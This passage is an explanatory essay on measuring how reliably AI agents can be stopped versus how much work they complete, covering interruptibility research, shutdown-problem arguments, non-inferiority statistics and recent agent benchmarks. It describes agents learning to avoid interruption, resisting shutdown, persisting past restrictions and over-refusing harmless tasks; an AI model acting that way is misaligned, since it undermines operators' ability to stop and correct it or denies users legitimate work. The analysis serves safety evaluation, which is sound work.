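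These results are a good reason to be careful about who may order a stop, but a poor reason to prefer B. B's weaker stop control would protect the company from bad orders only if the orders that fail were mostly the bad ones, and nothing suggests that they are. A tool call can keep running on a worker thread after a cancellation whether or not the duty manager was right to cancel, so B would still carry out about 97 of every 100 mistaken orders.

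The same is true of malicious orders. A dishonest employee could halt the maintenance agent just before a heatwave, and a 3% chance of failure would hardly discourage him. The company can do much more to prevent this by checking who sent each order, recording it, and letting a second person restart the work. Overrides need stricter checks than stops because an override can direct the agent to do new harm, while a malicious stop mostly deprives people of the agent's work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stronger control raises the question of who should have that authority.

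Before relying on an agent to reject only bad orders, an operator would need evidence that the agent is right about them more often than the operator is. Perhaps an agent could learn to do this, but a higher rate of completed tickets would not show that it had, because finishing a repair is a different skill from judging whether somebody had a good reason to halt it.

Even a justified stop can do harm if it leaves a pump off, and such a stop already counts as a failure. A therefore cannot reach 99.5% by halting abruptly.

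### How rewards for finishing can weaken stop control

So far, A's and B's scores have been fixed. But developers also use task success to train agents, which can affect how the agents respond to being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), explain the problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

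One example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. The second job is more important, so the robot should learn to prefer it. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the trip itself, going outside is then worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside.

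The robot learned from the interruptions as if they were part of the task, because they lowered its reward for one of the jobs. This happened even though nobody rewarded it for avoiding interruptions and the rewards correctly reflected which job mattered more. The same could happen with a maintenance agent if its developers reward it for closed tickets and give it nothing for tickets that an operator stopped. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is also likely to bias what the agent learns.

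They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. People would still shut the robot down in the rain, but it would keep valuing the outside job at 1. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings.

Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. The Q-learning algorithm estimates the value of an action by assuming the agent will make the best available choice at the next step. A forced stop does not change what the best choice is, so under certain conditions Q-learning is already safely interruptible. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the step the agent actually takes next, including any step forced by an interruption. It therefore learns to avoid places where interruptions happen, although Orseau and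 Armstrong say a simple change fixes this.

Their proofs let some interruptions fail at first, with the chance of success rising towards 100% over time, because an agent that was stopped successfully every time from the beginning might never explore enough to learn the task. Under one schedule that satisfies the conditions, an interruption works with probability 1 − 1/√n after the agent has been in a given situation n times. It would work 90% of the time after 100 visits and would not reach A's 99.5% until 40,000. Other schedules are faster, but the guarantee does not cover a learning agent that has to obey every order from its first day. Training the agent in a simulation, where a failed stop is harmless, would avoid most of the danger.

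These results concern simplified learning problems, and today's agents use language models with much more complicated training. The warehouse example therefore shows how rewards for completion could weaken stop control, but not how often they do. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas a more persistent model often kept trying. This is one company's account and does not identify rewards for completion as the cause, but it is a reason to repeat the stop trials whenever training has made an agent more persistent.

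### What it costs to make agents easy to stop

A company that chooses A leaves 8,000 more tickets a year unfinished. Some will be trivial, but others may concern a leak or a broken fire door, so choosing A can also harm people. Thorstad gives the most careful recent argument that people can give up too much for the ability to shut agents down.

Thorstad examines the claim that it would be hard to build a competent agent that could be shut down before it caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. One argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, so agents will tend to resist shutdown. He replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would keep it from achieving many of them.

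In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers to keep its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. He also finds that more patient agents, which give more weight to later results, will sacrifice more now to influence the button. Thorstad answers that these proofs describe an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. He argues that a request is evidence that something may be wrong, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. He compares this to his dog, which would like to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

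Thorstad's argument is a strong reply to anyone who treats resistance to shutdown as inevitable. It barely weakens the case for A, which does not assume any resistance. The failed cancellations in Khan's tests, for example, involved no model. Thorstad also limits his argument to existential catastrophes, so it has little bearing on how often an ordinary stop order fails or how much harm the failure does.

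His second point is more relevant to the choice between A and B. Some methods of making agents easy to shut down also make them worse at their work, which he calls a high "safety tax". One method trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins on a small grid. The game lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more steps. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button and collects both coins. An agent trained with this method presses it only some of the time, so it collects fewer coins on average. The loss could grow without limit if the longer game offered more coins.

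The researchers who developed this training designed their measure of usefulness with shutdown in mind, comparing each run with the best possible run of the same length. Both agents get a perfect score on that measure, so it does not show the loss of performance in coins. Thorstad notes that the researchers are aware of this. It is the reverse of the problem with A and B, where an average hid the loss of stop control.

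The off-switch game involves a similar tradeoff. A designer can make an agent more willing to wait by making it less certain about what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making the agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies reduces its value, and that its value falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

However, both of these drawbacks come from changing the agent's preferences or beliefs. An enforced stop can leave the model unchanged, and the tax can be very small, as it was with Khan's gate. So before giving up B's extra 8,000 tickets, the company should find out why 3% of B's stop orders fail. If the harness or the tools are the cause, a repair might raise B's stop effectiveness to A's level and keep its task success at 88%. If the cause is the model's response to a stop message, an enforced stop may still make up for it, but the company would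 need new trials of the combined stop to be sure.

Thorstad's warning also applies to judging agents by stop control alone. An agent that does nothing never causes a side effect after a stop order, though it has no stop-effectiveness score because it has no work in progress to stop. An agent that made one harmless search an hour could score 100% and still be useless. Thornley avoids this problem by requiring an agent to pursue its goals competently as well as shut down when told to. He adds that, in practice, developers may choose useful agents that don't shut down reliably if the only ones that do are useless.

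## How can two agents be compared on task success and stop control?

A company that wants a useful agent that it can stop should decide how to use the two scores before it sees them. A third invented agent, C, helps show what different rules permit. C completes 88% of its tickets, as B does, but its stop effectiveness is 99.2% rather than B's 97%. Agent A has 80% task success and 99.5% stop effectiveness.

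### Four rules for choosing

| Rule | What it permits | A or B? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score: multiply each rate by a fixed weight and add them | Any loss of stop control, if task success rises enough | B, with equal weights | C, with equal weights |
| Minimum level: reject agents below a set stop effectiveness, then take the highest task success | Any loss that stays above the minimum | A, with a minimum of 99% | C, with a minimum of 99% |
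| Strict priority: take the higher stop effectiveness, and use task success only to break ties | No loss, whatever the gain | A | A |
| Superiority with no worse control: call an agent better only if its stop control is no worse and its task success is better | A loss too small to matter | Neither is better | C |

A company can base a minimum level of stop effectiveness on the harm a failed stop would do. Unlike a weighted score, the minimum limits how many failed stops an agent can offset by completing more tickets. But stop effectiveness no longer counts once an agent meets the minimum. If the minimum is 99%, an agent at 99.0% that completes one more ticket in a thousand ranks above an agent at 99.9%.

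Strict priority can favour a nearly useless agent. It also means that task success rarely affects the choice, because measured stop-failure rates rarely tie. Suppose two agents each fail one stop in 200 on average. In 1,000 trials each, they would have the same number of failures only about 13% of the time. The other 87% of the time, the choice between them would depend on chance differences in their failure counts.

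The fourth rule avoids this if "no worse" means "not worse by more than a small margin". The rule suits a company that already has an agent and is considering a replacement. The company should also accept a replacement with better stop control if its task success is no worse. A version of B with a repaired harness might qualify that way.

### When neither agent is better

Under the fourth rule, neither agent is superior, because B has worse stop control and A completes fewer tickets. The two are not comparable until somebody decides how much a failed stop matters, so reporting "B is not superior" as "B is worse" would be a mistake.

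A company that already uses A can keep it. The rule does not settle the choice for a company that has no agent yet, so that company has to estimate the harm of a failed stop, as in the earlier break-even calculation. If it then chooses B, it should record the decision as a trade-off and state how many more failed stops it expects in return for the extra tickets.

A test may also fail to show that an agent is superior because the team ran too few trials. Running more trials can help with that problem, but it will not make A and B comparable.

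### Showing that a loss is small enough

Medical researchers often have to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, explain that noninferiority trials are for treatments that may have advantages other than efficacy. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* gives the example of blood-thinning tablets that do not require monitoring. Agent C's case is similar because it completes more tickets, and the company wants to know whether its stop control is good enough.

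An ordinary test for a difference cannot show that one agent's stop control is not meaningfully worse than another's, because a small study may miss a large difference. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a systematic review, found seven articles that wrongly claimed non-inferiority because a test for a difference was not significant.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. According to FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, researchers start from the hypothesis that the new drug is worse by at least a margin M. They reject that hypothesis only if the data rule out a loss that large. For two agents, the procedure is:

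1. Fix M, the largest acceptable loss of stop effectiveness, before testing.
2. Run the same kinds of stop trial on the current agent and the new one.
3. Calculate the loss and its upper confidence limit.
4. Accept the new agent's stop control only if that limit is below M.

If f is the share of stops that fail and n the number of trials, the one-sided 95% limit is approximately:

upper limit on the loss = (f_new − f_current) + 1.645 × √[f_new(1 − f_new) ÷ n_new + f_current(1 − f_current) ÷ n_current]

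Setting the margin requires a judgment about harm, so it cannot be done with statistics alone. The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, advises that no single rule for setting a margin covers every clinical situation. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes a drug trial with a margin of 15%, which would be far too large for a stop control.

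Even a one-percentage-point increase would triple agent A's failure rate, from 0.5% to 1.5%. A company that finds this unacceptable needs a smaller margin and more trials.

The FDA's guidance covers effectiveness and explicitly makes no recommendations about using these designs to assess a drug's safety. The same calculation can be used in stop trials, but the guidance's advice on choosing a margin does not apply. Drug researchers often allow a new drug to lose part of the old one's benefit over a placebo, typically no more than half. A fixed share like that is too lenient for stop control, because an operator would be unlikely to accept an agent that ignored half of all stop orders.

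### Three results with a margin of one point

| Failures with the current agent | Failures with the new agent | Measured loss | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 30 in 1,000 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | Fails |
| 5 in 1,000 | 8 in 1,000 | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | Passes |
| 1 in 200 | 2 in 200 | 0.5 points | 1.9 points | Inconclusive |

The first row could describe A and B. The lower confidence limit is about 1.5 points, which is also above the margin, so these trials show that B's stop control is worse than A's by more than the company was willing to accept.

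A and C could be an example of the second row. C had three more stop failures than A, but the trials rule out a loss of a full percentage point. To call C superior, the company must also show that C's task success is higher. If A completes 800 of 1,000 tickets and C completes 880, the lower 95% limit on the gain is about 5.3 percentage points, so C passes both parts of the rule.

In the last row, the new agent has one more failure than the current one. Its stop control might be almost two points worse or almost a point better, and 200 trials are too few to tell which. The company should not treat this as a pass just because the measured loss is below the margin.

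C's pass also depends on the confidence level. The FDA and the EMA normally use a one-sided 97.5% limit, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96. That raises C's limit to 1.004 points, so C narrowly fails. The company therefore has to fix the confidence level in advance, along with the margin.

All these limits rely on a normal approximation, which is poor when there are few failures. A score method handles rare failures better, and it raises C's limit from 0.89 to 0.97 points and the limit in the last row from 1.9 to 2.5. If neither agent fails in 200 trials, the approximation gives an upper limit of zero, as though the team had proved the agents identical, whereas a score method gives 1.3 points. Teams should use exact or score methods when failure counts are small, as they usually will be with good stop controls.

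An agent can also pass while being demonstrably worse. If A failed 50 times in 10,000 trials and C failed 80 times, the loss in stop control would lie between about 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. C would clearly look worse than A, but by less than the margin. The FDA includes this situation among its examples for drugs. "Non-inferior" is therefore a slightly misleading name, and a report should give the size of the loss beside it.

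### How many trials the comparison needs

Suppose that both agents really have a stop effectiveness of 99% and that the company wants an 80% chance of a pass. With p for stop effectiveness, the number of trials for each agent is:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ M²

The 0.842 comes from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the power of the test. With a margin of one point, the formula gives about 1,225 trials per agent, or about 1,555 at the regulators' stricter confidence level. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. If the new agent is really 0.3 points worse, the company needs about 2,870 trials per agent to have the same 80% chance of passing the new agent.

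These numbers assume independent trials, which rerunning the same few tickets would not provide.

The trials must also be able to expose a bad stop control. If testers stop both agents only between steps, each may pass every time, and the comparison won't show how either responds to a stop during a slow tool call. Medical statisticians call a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one assay sensitivity. *Through the looking glass*, an article on non-inferiority, warns that a trial without it may detect no difference between the groups and so find a useless treatment non-inferior.

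In medicine, a third group of patients who receive a placebo can reveal this problem, but withholding a treatment that works is often unethical. Agent testers who use simulated tools can avoid this difficulty by including a copy of agent A with a known fault, such as a missing check in the accounts queue. If the faulty copy also passes, the trials are too easy.

Mixing up the two groups also makes a pass more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients receive the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. The same could happen if some of C's trials ran with A's harness, so testers should check the version in every log.

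### Small losses over many releases

Companies update agents often, and small losses of control can add up even if each update passes a comparison with the one before. Suppose A is the first release, each later release loses 0.3 percentage points of stop effectiveness, and the team runs enough trials for each to pass. The ninth update would have a stop effectiveness of 96.8%, which is worse than the level the company rejected in B.

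Medical researchers call this bio-creep. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment can become the comparator for the next generation of trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the concern about stents and valves because manufacturers may test new devices only against the previous generation.

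The remedy for agents is to compare every release with the same reference agent. If A remains the reference, the fourth update in the example is 1.2 points worse than A, which exceeds the margin even though each step was small. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original drug's placebo trials, not only on a later comparison between two drugs.

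A fixed reference can be hard to keep because the company that hosts A's model may withdraw it, and old results may not be a fair comparison once the tickets or tools change. The reference might also have been poor from the start. An absolute minimum standard protects against both problems. For example, the company could require the upper 95% limit on every release's failure rate to be below 1.5%. C, with eight failures in 1,000 trials, has a limit of about 1.4% and would just pass.

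Minor changes need attention too, because a team may not retest after every one. Srivastava's R-BED framework grades changes by size, and by default a small patch requires at most a review of the existing evidence. The framework does not track the total number of small patches, and Srivastava recommends that organisations set their own limit on it.

Testing several candidates also raises the chance of releasing one whose loss is too large. An agent whose loss is exactly one point should pass a correctly designed test 5% of the time. If a team tests ten such agents and releases whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The team should report every candidate it tested and repeat the test on the winner with new tickets.

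### Passing in each high-risk condition

An overall pass can hide a serious failure in one condition. The following results have the same totals as the earlier comparison between A and C:

| When the order came | Trials per agent | A's failures | C's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a tool call | 100 | 1 | 7 |
| At any other time | 900 | 4 | 1 |
| All trials | 1,000 | 5 | 8 |

C passes overall but fails 7% of stops during tool calls. Its loss in that condition is six points, with a lower limit of about 1.5, so even 100 trials are enough to show that the loss exceeds the margin. The company should therefore apply the rule separately in each condition where a failed stop could do serious harm.

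Testing several conditions does not require a stricter confidence level if the agent must pass in all of them. An agent with a full-point loss in one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and therefore of passing overall. But a good agent is also more likely to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each of three conditions, and the results are independent, it has only a 51% chance of passing in all three. To restore the overall chance to 80%, the team needs about 1,900 trials per agent in each condition.

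Testing each condition separately is expensive. It is better to limit the expense by choosing fewer high-risk conditions, based on how much harm a late side effect could do, than by pooling them. It is also better to keep the agent out of any condition with an inconclusive result. For instance, C could answer tenants and search records while a person continues to place the orders.

### Research that keeps the measures apart

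*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways for people to control an agent during a simulated day. The 113 participants had no professional software background. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 necessary for its tasks and seven that went beyond them. One group approved or rejected every action. Another decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. The third wrote four standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

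The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Completion of necessary actions remained high in all three groups. Participants with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Yet they felt no less in control than the other groups.

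Yan reports blocked overreach and completed tasks side by side as separate results, because a system could block more overreach simply by blocking everything. Completion was high in every group, but Yan does not claim that the groups were equivalent on it, because the study plan set no non-inferiority margin. The experiment tested permissions for individual actions in a scripted simulation, so it does not measure how often attempts to stop an agent succeed.

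Srivastava's R-BED framework goes further and does not allow an overall score. It sorts evidence into technical failures, controls and consequences, and good evidence in one area cannot make up for missing evidence in another. In his invented example, a refund agent gets a new server-side check that blocks all 60 attempts at an excessive refund, which meets the limit set for the check. The agent still qualifies only for a restricted trial on 5% of tickets for 30 days, because there is no evidence from realistic use that it never completes an unauthorised refund. A higher task score would not change this decision. Srivastava acknowledges that no one has yet tested whether the framework leads to better decisions.

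*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) separates task results from six control decisions: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm and recover. It tested eight models on 1,342 written scenarios, and no model came first on every measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right control decision 95% of the time, the best result, but scored only 0.28 for remaining useful when a harmless task included suspicious text, because it refused too often. GPT-5.4 mini chose the right control decision 91% of the time and scored 0.98 for remaining useful. An average of the two measures would favour GPT-5.4 mini without showing where Haiku fell short.

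Mazaheri and Mazaheri propose no universal score and warn against treating their results as a stable ranking. One AI model wrote all the scenarios and their correct answers, and no person checked even a sample of them. Their "stop" category also includes cases where the agent itself decides to stop, without an operator's order.

### When more halts mean less work

The clearest recent example of the tradeoff also concerns agents that stop themselves. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 data-analysis tasks based on industrial projects. Some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, an agent should not analyse variation in a product if the gauge that measured it is unreliable. The researchers created versions of the tasks in which the same check succeeds or fails, so continuing is right in one version and wrong in the other.

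With ordinary instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right choice in 23% of the decisions where it should have halted or changed course. When Peng and colleagues told it that a justified stop would count as completing the task, that figure rose to 79%. But its rate of correct continuation when the planned analysis was valid fell from 82% to 67%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight correct halts and correct continuations each get. Astra faced 52 decisions where it should have halted and 248 where it should have continued, so it made about 29 more correct halts and 37 fewer correct continuations. Its accuracy across all 300 decisions fell from about 72% to 69%, while the equal-weight average of its correct-halt and correct-continuation rates rose from 52.5% to 73%. A factory manager can't use either number to decide whether an invalid analysis is worse than an unfinished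 one.

Under this scoring, an agent fails if it runs a forbidden calculation, even if its report omits the result. When experts instead judged the reports of 11 of the models, the gap between the rates of correct continuation and correct halting shrank from 73 points to 25. Invalid results would therefore reach readers less often than the low halting rates suggest.

Peng and colleagues conclude that a change that increases correct halts must also preserve correct continuation at the same points. Some changes came close. With the new instruction, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% on halting, and its correct continuation stayed at 81%. In a follow-up on fewer tasks, a plain statement of the rules helped DeepSeek V4 Pro halt correctly without a noticeable loss of correct continuation, but it reduced Astra's correct continuation by 42 points.

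No operator sent a stop order in any of these tasks, so the results do not measure stop effectiveness. The paired design can still help a team improve a cooperative stop. If a new instruction makes the maintenance agent respond to more stop messages, the team should repeat the runs that had no stop order and those that had unauthorised orders, to see whether unnecessary halts have also increased. An enforced stop, such as Khan's external gate, does not necessarily cause more unnecessary halts.
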